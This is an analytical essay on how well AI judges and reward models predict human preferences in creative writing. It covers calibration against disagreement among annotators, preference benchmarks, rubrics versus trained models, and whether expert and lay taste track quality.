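Asking a chatbot how confident it is may not produce the second figure. Lail gave GPT-5.6-terra written descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict 100 rolls of each and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 91 when the description contained no information about the die's bias, and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost perfect.

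Lail instead estimates ignorance from outside the AI judge, with a small statistical model that uses existing human labels to learn how far to trust the judge on each item. The test with real people used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sending the items with the highest estimated ignorance for more labels removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The method might help a poetry magazine decide which submissions its human editors should read, but so far there is little evidence that it works better than counting how many people have read each one.

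### Predicting a vote and predicting the majority

Researchers can also mismeasure calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of critics prefer B in each of 100 pairs, and a model gives B a probability of 60% each time, which matches the split exactly. The majority prefers B in all 100 pairs, so grading against the majority counts the model as 100% accurate at 60% confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40.

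Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem on ChaosNLI in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They built an "oracle" that reported the annotators' split for each item. Its ECE, measured the usual way, was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model. They then applied temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by a single factor. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human split only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, so most of the apparent improvement had little to do with predicting how people would divide.

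Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with people's votes on each item separately. This also avoids the problem with averages in the rhyming example, but it requires many votes per poem, because a single vote gives almost no information about how divided readers are.

Their objection applies to a probability about one judge's choice. A model could also predict the majority's choice, and it is reasonable to grade that prediction against the majority. A model can consistently estimate that about 60% of critics prefer B and that there is a 95% chance that most critics do. If the standard is the joint verdict of qualified critics, the 95% may be the more useful figure. A model asked for one of these figures should not be graded as if it had been asked for the other.

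### Marks out of ten

Some AI critics give scores instead of probabilities, and researchers also call adjusting those scores "calibration". *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) notes that AI judges differ systematically from human raters in how strict they are and how much of the scale they use. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a fixed set of 32 items, then shifting and stretching its scores so that their average and spread match those of human raters.

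After such an adjustment, an 8 from the model should be about as rare as an 8 from a person. This helps when comparing marks, but it doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of anything, or show that the right poems got the 8s. Randomly reassigning the human marks for 100 poems would also produce a perfect match in distribution. Shifting and stretching the marks keeps the poems in the same order, so a model that ranks Ogilby above Milton will still do so afterwards.

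### Training a model to predict the split

Li and colleagues tried to teach AI judges to state p* directly. They trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on pairs of answers to general questions and instructions. In one method, the models learned to reproduce the split from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. In the other, they practiced on 50,000 pairs with a single vote each, and reinforcement learning gave them this reward for stating the probability p:

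R = 1 − (p − y)²

The model's score is one minus the Brier penalty. A model can learn to predict 70% from votes that are all 0 or 1 because predicting the true share gives the highest average score. If 70% of people prefer B, a model that predicts 70% scores an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 0.79. If it predicts 90% or 50%, it averages only 0.75.

Li and colleagues measured the error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the share of ten votes. The error was 0.1255 when they asked the untrained Gemma for its confidence, and 0.0764 after training with the Brier reward. The square roots of these figures give a typical miss of about 35 percentage points before training and about 28 after. Some of the remaining error comes from the votes, since ten votes from an evenly divided population typically miss the true share by about 16 points. Even so, the trained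 model would often have trouble telling a close contest from a clear preference.

The single-vote method also beat the ten-vote method, which left Gemma's error at 0.0972, although both used 50,000 votes in total. This is encouraging for training a critic on art, where most records contain one person's choice. Checking the critic would still require many votes on the same works.

Training also made the verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order, Qwen originally kept the same verdict in only about half of the pairs, but it did so in 90% after training with the Brier reward. If a critic's probability changes when two poems are swapped, it partly reflects their order rather than the poems themselves.

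The biggest weakness is the reference population, because it contained no people. The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing seven personas. One was an arts critic instructed to weigh originality, style and engagement, but it supplied only about one vote in ten because the "everyday user" had four times the weight of each of the others. The fall from 0.1255 to 0.0764 shows that Gemma got better at predicting Gemini's votes. Li and colleagues separately tested the trained Gemma's verdicts, but not its probabilities, against those of three human experts per item. It agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

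Temperature scaling, a much simpler fix that doesn't require retraining the model, did nearly as well. It reduced Gemma's error to 0.0839 and gave a slightly lower ECE than training with the Brier reward (0.083 against 0.088).

The ECE figures are weak evidence, however, because Li and colleagues computed them against the majority's choice, which Baan and colleagues had warned against. They also left out ties, the most evenly divided pairs.

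Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models' probabilities reflect disagreement among judges, not the models' own uncertainty. To show both, a model would have to give a range of possible values for p*, as in the ghazal example, and they expect this to make training considerably harder.

### Do existing models know when people disagree?

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each question has four answers, one of them correct. They converted each model's scores into probabilities that each answer was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so accuracy can't substitute for a measure of calibration. The result doesn't easily apply to poems, because the models were compared against the benchmark's correct answers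 rather than the preferences of people who disagree.

Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be wrong about longer rankings. Suppose judges rank three novels, and all six possible orders are equally common. A model predicts that a third of judges choose the order 1-2-3, another third choose 3-2-1, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. In both the model's predictions and the judges' actual rankings, each novel beats each of the others half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it gives novel 2 a one in six chance of being a judge's favorite, when the true figure is one in three.

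This matters for art because critics often form rival schools. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result, that identifying the different types of judge behind a set of votes requires rankings of at least three items, not just pairs. A model trained only on pairwise votes may therefore predict a 50-50 split correctly but be unable to learn whether it reflects two opposed schools or a lot of individual variation.

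The closest evidence to artistic response comes from emotion labeling. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. Several people had already labeled each comment with emotions such as amusement or annoyance. The models' answers tended to vary more on comments that people disagreed about, but the correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, after training on labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47. Adjusting the language models' outputs afterwards narrowed the gap between their answers and the human ones by at most 14%.

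Only three to five people labeled each comment, so the measure of human disagreement is noisy, which would lower any model's correlation. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa did twice as well on the same comments. The four models were also fairly small, and a model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to how people differ. Still, the models did best on emotions with obvious verbal signs, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realization. Readers' responses to a poem probably depend on context at least as much.

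### Can a realist accept p* as the target?

A realist about artistic quality believes that one poem can be better than another whatever anyone prefers. On this view, p* is evidence, possibly good evidence, of which poem is better, but it does not make the poem better.

An established way to handle disagreement between annotators is to assume that every item has one correct label and that some annotators are more reliable than others. Li and colleagues cite a classic example, a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. More recent work, including Li and colleagues' own, treats disagreement as a sign of real differences between people. A realist would usually prefer the older approach, at least for judges who are trying to assess quality.

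On the older approach, the share of critics who prefer a poem can be very different from the probability that it is better. Suppose that each critic independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two poems, and that we start with no idea which is better. If 60 of 100 critics choose B, the odds that B is better are 1.5²⁰ to one, or more than 3,000 to one, so B is almost certainly better even though 40 critics chose the other poem. But as with the test of time, this works only if the critics judge independently. A shared prejudice could lead most of them to choose the worse poem.

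So a realist can accept p* as a training target if the model presents its answer as the share of judges who prefer B, not as the probability that B is better.

For the realist, "80% likely to be better" expresses a degree of belief about a fact. The model is calibrated if B really is better in 80% of the pairs where it gives B an 80% chance. We can't count those cases directly, because no dataset records which poem is really better. We can only use a substitute, such as the critics' joint verdict or lasting admiration, and estimate how often the substitute is right.

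Suppose a model is calibrated to the critics' joint verdicts and gives an 80% chance that the verdict will favor B. If the critics are right nine times out of ten, regardless of what the model predicted, the chance that B is better is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If they are right only six times out of ten, the chance is 56%. We can use preference data to check whether the 80% is accurate, but to estimate how often the critics are right, we need an argument about why we should trust them.

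Someone who thinks the public's majority preference determines which poem is better would read the figures differently. If 80% of the public prefers B, then B is better by that standard, and a model given that share should assign a probability of 100% to B being better. If "better" means better for one reader drawn at random from that public, the model should assign 80%.

A realist who accepts Hume's blameless disagreements faces a further problem. If good critics divide because of temperament, perhaps neither poem is better, and the probabilities that A is better and that B is better don't have to add up to 100%. A sensible answer might be 15% for A, 15% for B and 70% for neither. A model that has to split 100% between A and B would report this as 50% for B, the same figure it would give if one poem were certainly better and each were equally likely to be the better one.

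## How well do models predict which writing people prefer?

In most tests of AI critics on writing, researchers give a model two texts, one of which people preferred, and count how often it picks that one, without asking for a probability. Guessing scores about 50%, but even a perfect model might score below 100% because readers disagree. If 70% of readers prefer one story in each pair, and each label records one reader's choice, a model that always picks the majority's favorite would score only about 70%.

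### Choosing between AI-written texts

Researchers trained 11 annotators for WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote all the texts from prompts, such as one asking for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, and *Beyond Correctness* describes the remaining pairs as matched for correctness and length, so that a model can't succeed just by spotting mistakes.

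*Beyond Correctness* tested how often models pick the writing that people prefer. Four reward models that output a numeric score averaged 52.7%, and 14 chatbots given only a prompt averaged 53.9%. The best of three reward models that reason before judging scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper concludes that ordinary preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning.

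The detailed results show much less clearly that reasoning helps. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while one of the numeric models scored 62.6%, so the case for reasoning rests mainly on one model. The model that scored 56.8% is from the same family as the winner and the same size, so something besides reasoning must matter a lot. Reasoning didn't reliably help the chatbots either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%.

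The average for numeric models is also doubtful. Two of the four, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. AceMath was built to score mathematics. The researchers also didn't train any of the four models on comparisons like these before testing them, so the low average is weak evidence of what a numeric model could learn.

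*Beyond Correctness* treats both averages as no better than chance. That would be wrong for a single model judging 1,800 pairs. If the model were guessing, its score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1800), or about 1.2 percentage points, so 53.9% is 3.3 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a score that far from 50% about once in 1,000 tries, and 52.7% would also be unusual.

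An average over many models hides the differences between them. Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) were far above chance in English. In Chinese, o3 picked the annotators' favorite only 42% of the time, nearly four standard errors below chance, which would rarely happen if it were guessing. It seems to have had consistent preferences that often conflicted with the annotators', and averaging its score with those of models that agreed with them gives a figure near 50%.

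The paper also emphasizes that models' accuracy varies widely by genre, with AceMath falling to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly every model's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of 1/11, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs. If so, AceMath got two right, and one more correct answer would have raised its score by nine points.

Finally, the pairs are less well matched than the description implies. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). The genres include résumés, meeting minutes and product manuals as well as poems and fiction. Annotators could also mark a text down for being in the wrong language or starting every paragraph with a subheading, so some pairs may test ordinary competence. AI models wrote all the texts, so the test can't show whether a model would recognize an unusual human writer.

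### Predicting Reddit's favorites

LitBench uses stories that people wrote and other people voted on. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the stories average 550 words. All the test stories date from 2023 or later, and all the training stories are older.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models trained on LitBench picked the story Reddit voters preferred 78% of the time, whether they scored each story or output only the letter of the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best chatbot without this training, reached 73%. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 58%. The best reward model that produced scores was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so training on voters' choices between stories compensated for a large difference in size.

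How the pairs were selected mattered more than how many there were. When Fein and colleagues trained a small model on 395,000 pairs without requiring the more popular story to be the later one, its accuracy leveled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that met that requirement but weren't corrected for length, it reached 70%, but usually just picked the longer story. The same model did better with the 43,827 cleaned pairs.

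The researchers read 50 of the pairs to see what kind of story wins on Reddit. The more popular stories often had a twist or a surprising joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. The less popular ones were often dry or confusing, but bad grammar was seldom the problem. A good twist is a fair reason to prefer a story, but it is also easy to notice on a quick first reading.

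Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on the chatbots, some asking which story was better and others asking which would get more upvotes, and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Some of the chatbots' scores may therefore reflect their predictions of what Reddit users would prefer rather than their own judgments of the stories.

The trained model did much worse on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the numeric reward model ranked them, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model's judgment carries over to new writing, and it did beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed at chance. But these pairs should have been the easiest for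 the model to get right, because they came from opposite ends of its ranking.

One possible reason is that stories a chatbot writes for one prompt are more alike than stories by 64 different people. The crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's voters. Or the model may have learned to recognize what makes a Reddit post popular, which is less useful for stories that Reddit users didn't write.

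### Does it help to reason first?

Fein and colleagues found that a judge trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 72% on LitBench, while a version that gave only a letter scored 78%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, found the opposite on 500 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters. Their reasoning model scored 68.3%, while a numeric reward model of the same size scored 54.1%.

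| Test | Whose choices | Best numeric reward model | Best chatbot without special training | Best reward model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* (English) | Trained annotators | 62.6% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 78% | 73% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters | 54.1% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

How the models learned to reason may explain some of this. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. The model in *Rewarding Creativity* also started by imitating another model's explanations, which got it to 63.1%. It then gained another 5.2 points through reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for correct verdicts. An explanation can sound like good criticism and still lead to the wrong verdict, so it makes sense that rewarding correct verdicts helped.

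The amount of data probably matters too. LitBench's numeric model learned from tens of thousands of choices by one community. The screenwriters supplied only about 4,000 of the training pairs, and the rest came from verdicts that several AI models agreed on. A numeric model may need more human choices than that to do well.

All the chatbots in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

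### Can taste be written down?

A rubric would often be more useful to a writer than a reward model's score alone. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or chatbot can apply to any story. But philosophers have long disagreed about whether rules can capture good taste.

The critics Hume describes rely on general rules, but Kant thought no rule could prove something beautiful. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he imagines someone reading him a poem he dislikes, then quoting famous critics to show that it obeys all their rules. Kant says he would cover his ears, and would sooner believe the rules were wrong than let them decide his judgment. He accepts general statements such as "roses are beautiful", but only as summaries of judgments people made by looking at individual roses.

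The British philosopher Frank Sibley made a similar argument in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959). Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting has pale colors and thin lines, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley argued that no list of plain features guarantees an aesthetic quality like delicacy. Pale colors and thin lines may make one painting delicate and another washed out. A plain description can still rule some qualities out. For example, a painting made up only of very pale blues and grays can't be garish.

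Sibley also considered a person who has no taste but wants to hide it. This person studies what critics say, works out some generalizations, and often says the right thing. Sibley thought such a person could never be very confident about a new work, because a small change can ruin a work. A reward model is in a similar position, although it has many more examples to generalize from.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended general criteria, holding that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favor, even when its faults outweigh them. This is easier to reconcile with Sibley than it looks, because Sibley mainly argues that we can't deduce such qualities from plain features, and Beardsley's claim is about what makes a work good once we can see that it has them.

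Anyone can check some of the criteria in a fiction rubric, such as whether a story has short paragraphs, but others take some taste to apply, such as whether "the rhythm holds". If a rubric with the second kind of criteria works, that doesn't refute Sibley, because whoever applies it has to supply the taste. Kant and Sibley also wouldn't be refuted if plain features predicted most people's choices, since both deny only that such features can *prove* a verdict. Researchers can separately measure how well written criteria work in practice.

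### Programs, rubrics and direct training

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question so far. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: fiction, humor, journalism, law, academic research, mathematics and computer code. Most of its 317 million human judgments come from vote and engagement totals, and about 219 million are reactions to news organizations' tweets. All the judgments come from ordinary life, such as readers upvoting a story or an editor choosing one for a list.

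The researchers compared three ways of predicting these judgments:

- Programs measure things that software can check. For stories, one program estimates the shape of the plot from the paragraphing and the density of action.
- Rubrics add criteria in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud" or "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model grades each text on every criterion, and another model learns from people's choices how much weight each grade should get.
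- The full model reads the text itself and learns directly from people's choices.

The criteria came partly from existing guides and rules and partly from language models' comparisons of successful and unsuccessful texts.

Spangher and colleagues report their results as AUC ("area under the curve"). For stories, this is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. For example, if a model gives two popular stories 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.6 and 0.2, the popular story scores higher in three of the four pairs of one popular and one unpopular story, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and it doesn't measure calibration.

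For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs reached an AUC of 0.61, rubrics 0.67 and the full model 0.79. To work out how much of the crowd's preference the rubrics captured, the researchers subtract the 0.5 that guessing would earn:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

The researchers' finding that only 57% of crowd preference for stories can be articulated comes from comparing how well two models predict that preference. It doesn't mean that readers could explain 57% of their reasons. The same calculation gives about 85% for jokes on Reddit, which surprised the researchers because they had expected humor to be one of the hardest things to put into words.

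The two approaches also favor different writing. Spangher and colleagues had language models write thousands of stories and compared how the two approaches ranked them. The rubrics favored rising stakes, payoffs and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubrics' top-ranked story out of 22 was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue. The full model's top-ranked story was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story about tenth.

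Nobody voted on those stories, so we don't know which choice readers would have preferred. On real Reddit stories, when the two approaches picked different winners for the same prompt, the full model matched the voters' choice about one and a half times as often as the rubrics did.

### How much of the gap is about the writing?

The full model might beat the rubrics by using clues unrelated to a story's quality, which is a danger with found data. In an early version of one dataset of very short stories, the researchers downloaded the winners from live websites and the losers from an archive. Traces of the download method alone predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90, until the researchers downloaded everything from the archive.

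For Reddit stories, they listed 70 suspect cues and removed the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict. The model's AUC fell from 0.79 to about 0.74. Using the lower figure in the calculation above raises the share that rubrics capture from 57% to 70%, although the rubrics' own score might also fall if adjusted the same way.

But some of these cues, which include staccato paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks, may be relevant to quality. A critic might well think that staccato paragraphs make a horror story better or worse. Calling them a distraction from quality is itself an aesthetic judgment, so the 0.74 figure probably leaves out some real taste along with the false clues.

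Timing is a more serious problem, because a story posted early gets more readers and so more chances of an upvote. Timing information, including a story's place in the thread, predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.83, higher than the full model achieved by reading the story. When the researchers added timing to the cues they controlled for, the full model's advantage over the rubrics fell from 0.097 to 0.037. The advantage fell by only about 30% in a second check, which compared stories at similar places in the thread.

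Some of the gap remains, but its size depends on how one controls for timing. Early posters may also be keener and better writers, so correcting for timing may remove some real differences in quality. LitBench is less exposed to the advantage of posting early, since its more popular stories were always posted later.

### What the expert list shows

Spangher and colleagues report no gap for expert best-of lists in fiction, but the evidence is too limited to conclude that experts, unlike crowds, can explain their taste.

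The finding of no gap between the rubrics and the full model comes from one task, predicting the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual selection of very short stories. The rubrics reached an AUC of only 0.605, and the full model did no better. The gap is missing because neither predicted the choices well. Even if the rubrics capture everything the model learned, both may miss many of the experts' reasons.

The task was also unusually hard. A guest editor picks the Top 50 from a longlist, so experts had already approved the stories that lost. The full model also had only 1,246 stories to learn from, compared with about 77,000 for Reddit upvotes. The amount of training data makes a large difference. In a separate test on the Reddit stories, a model trained on 6,000 of them reached an AUC of about 0.71, while one trained on all 77,000 reached 0.80. A gap might well appear with as many expert choices. Other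 evidence is needed to show how expert taste differs from the public's.

### Is the rest tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but can't fully state, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the gap between the rubrics and the full model may reflect tacit knowledge that communities of readers share. They say they haven't proved this, and they argue for it mostly by ruling out other explanations.

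Increasing the rubrics from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, but the gains were shrinking, and the researchers estimate that more criteria of this kind would never raise it above 0.668. They also tested whether poor grading could explain the gap. Using several other language models as graders, with instructions rewritten for each, made almost no difference for stories. More elaborate ways of combining the grades didn't help either. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46), as one might expect if the missing knowledge belonged to a group.

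These checks make it unlikely that a few more criteria of the same sort would close the gap. They don't rule out a better rubric, because no expert in fiction wrote one for the study. The graders were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a much stronger model might better judge whether "the rhythm holds". The correlation with the number of judges is also modest, and crowd votes differ from editors' choices in other ways, including how much they depend on timing.

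One experiment in the study suggests that much of what the rubrics miss can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each Reddit story without seeing the votes, and the researchers then trained a model to predict popularity from the descriptions alone. With all the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.67 for the rubrics. The descriptions therefore preserved about 77% of the full text's advantage over the rubrics.

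The model did about as well in a smaller version of the experiment, in which the researchers rewrote the descriptions as flat plot summaries to remove any verdicts, such as "a moving tale". The descriptions differed in content, reporting a comic twist or a reversal of expectations for 41% of the popular stories and 31% of the others.

In this experiment, a short description of a story contains most of what the model needs to predict the votes, so most of the relevant features can be put into words. But nobody has stated the standard, meaning how those features combine to make a story popular. A twist may improve a comic story and spoil a sad one, and the model learned such patterns from tens of thousands of votes. This resembles Sibley's point that the same feature can help one work and hurt another. However, the model predicted upvotes from plot summaries, which leave out most of what a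 critic would mean by style. Since it still predicted them well, Reddit's votes may depend less on style than a critic's verdict would.

The gap could therefore come from shared taste, patterns that are complicated but can be put into words, and leftover effects of timing, and we can't tell from its size how much each contributes. This may not matter to a developer who wants to predict votes, since direct training works better either way. It matters to a writer who wants to know why the model preferred another story, because the full model gives no reasons and the rubrics give reasons that account for only part of readers' choices.

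### Showing examples instead of stating rules

Kant thought that because taste has no rules, it needs examples of long-admired work more than any other ability does. A developer who wants a model to judge like a particular critic must likewise choose between asking the critic for criteria and collecting the critic's verdicts.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried both with nine experts who scored business proposals, not art, on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, match each expert's scores, and counted only exact matches.

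With no information about the expert, the model matched 16% of the scores on average. After it saw a few proposals the expert had scored, the average rose to 27%, and the match improved for all nine experts. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the model's weights to build in facts about each expert. Compared with including only the expert's professional background, including their stated criteria as well made the match worse for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and improved it for one. Adding the expert's explanations of particular scores didn't help either.

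The two experiments aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that examples work better than criteria. One put the examples in the prompt, while the other added the criteria through a technique designed for editing facts, such as the capital of a country. A model might make better use of criteria in its prompt.

Scored examples show a model how strict an expert is, as well as what the expert likes. On innovativeness, which is probably the closest of these qualities to artistic merit, the edited model matched only 4% of the experts' scores. Random guessing would do better on a five-point or even a ten-point scale, so the model probably used a different part of the scale from the experts. A few scored examples could correct that without teaching the model anything about what makes an idea innovative.

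The experts' criteria may also have been inaccurate, because Lin and colleagues collected them after the scoring, when people may describe how they think they ought to judge instead of how they did. The experts' standards also shifted. When the researchers asked for some of the proposals to be scored again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores. If critics of fiction change their minds as often, a model that perfectly learned a critic's verdicts could still fail to predict that critic's later ones.

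## Do people's preferences track quality?

A model that learned people's choices perfectly would also learn their mistakes. Developers can correct some of these, but only after identifying them. Fein and colleagues, for example, stopped length from predicting which Reddit story won. There is little to correct if people mostly prefer good work because it is good, but if they prefer what is easy, familiar or already popular, a more accurate model of their preferences won't be a better judge of art.

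### Trained writers and ordinary readers

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with AI models at imitating acclaimed authors. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programs. For each task, a writer picked an author such as Alice Munro or Haruki Murakami, read 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style, and wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words from a summary of something the author had written. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. The study covered 50 authors and produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI text on the same content.

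The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on books by 30 living authors, one author at a time, and compared its new imitations with the writers' imitations in 90 pairs. The 28 writers were the expert judges, but never judged their own work, and the lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the US and UK. The researchers didn't tell the judges which texts came from AI. For each pair, three experts and five lay judges each chose the better-written text, and the majority decided.

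| AI text | Pairs | Experts chose the human text | Lay judges chose the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 150 | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| After training on the author's books | 90 | 37.8% | 31.1% |

In their abstract, Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". That is clearly true after fine-tuning. When the models were only prompted, a majority of the lay judges chose the AI text in 84 of 150 pairs, but that lean could easily be luck, since coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The body of the paper describes this result as no clear preference, which is more accurate.

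The experts' reversal is harder to attribute to chance, although the two tests used different sets of models and authors. It also suggests that the experts weren't just spotting AI text and rejecting it. After fine-tuning, they mostly didn't pick the human writing, even though one of them said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person".

For the prompted texts, the result depends heavily on who judges. The experts chose the human text in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, so the two majorities must have disagreed on at least 38.7% of pairs. A model that predicted every lay verdict would therefore match the experts on at most 61.3% of pairs, while always choosing the human text would match them on 82.7%.

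The lay judges don't look like people who share the experts' taste but apply it less reliably. If each lay judge had agreed with the expert verdict 60% of the time, whichever text the experts chose, a majority of five would have agreed with it 68% of the time, and lay majorities would have picked the human text in about 62% of the pairs. They actually picked it in 44%, which is more than four standard errors lower. Recruiting more lay judges therefore probably wouldn't have brought their verdict any closer to the experts'.

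### What each group liked

The judges also explained their choices. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well, was organized or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually called a passage "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made it so. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

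Experts wrote more than lay judges (126 words on average, against 79) and pointed to particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery, and whether a passage justified its tone. In one pair, an expert liked a passage full of internet slang because it conveyed the character's voice, while a lay judge had to reread it and preferred the plainer passage.

Ease of reading may also explain why non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, above poems by famous poets. Porter and Machery, who reported this result in 2024, suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) reports that participants also liked AI images more than human-made ones, though such a result depends heavily on which human works the researchers choose. If the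 public's preference is the standard, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote better poems than the famous poets. Anyone who finds that absurd, as Hume found it absurd to rank Ogilby with Milton, must conclude that these ratings measured something other than quality.

Clarity is a virtue, and a reader who gets lost may have found a fault in the writing. Experts consider it too. After learning that they had preferred AI texts, one of the writers admitted to looking "primarily for just readability". Comparing short excerpts out of context probably encourages everyone to focus on readability.

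*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer original writing. GPT-5 picked out the surprising or original phrases in pairs of texts, and the researchers checked whether experts and the crowd preferred the text with more of them for its length. Each step up the novelty scale multiplied the odds that experts would choose a text by 1.88. For the crowd, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.24, which was barely distinguishable from no effect. GPT-5 also flagged phrases that didn't fit their context. The crowd was less likely to choose texts with more of these phrases, but they made no detectable difference to the experts' choices.

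There is only weak evidence that experts value originality and crowds don't. The experts compared human and AI imitations of famous authors, while the crowd compared two chatbots' answers on a public website. For the experts, novelty may partly have been a sign that a person wrote the text. The difference between the two effects is also only about 1.5 times its standard error. GPT-5 was poor at finding the ill-fitting phrases that professional writers objected to, so the experts may not have considered the phrases it picked out to be faults.

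### Do experts agree because they see more?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 among experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 among lay judges. If judges pick each of the two answers equally often, two experts would agree on about 71% to 84% of pairs, and two lay judges on about 54% to 61%.

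Part of the experts' remaining disagreement may come from slips rather than different tastes. Two experts with identical taste who each misjudged one pair in ten would agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. To separate slips from taste, researchers have to give the same expert the same pair twice. When Lin and colleagues asked their business experts to score proposals again, most of the scores changed by a point. Scores on a scale change more easily than choices between two texts, so critics choosing between poems may well be more consistent, but we need repeated judgments of art to know.

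Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they see quality, either. They might agree because their training taught them to notice things that are really in the work, or because it taught them all the same fashion.

Some evidence suggests that experts notice more. Two experts who compared imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux separately criticized the same text for explaining how uncomfortable the narrator felt in an expensive restaurant, instead of letting the details show it. Anyone can check that the explanation is in the text. Two other experts praised the same image, a blue tulip-shaped pot, in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. These experts resemble Sancho's kinsmen, who could both taste that something was in the wine.

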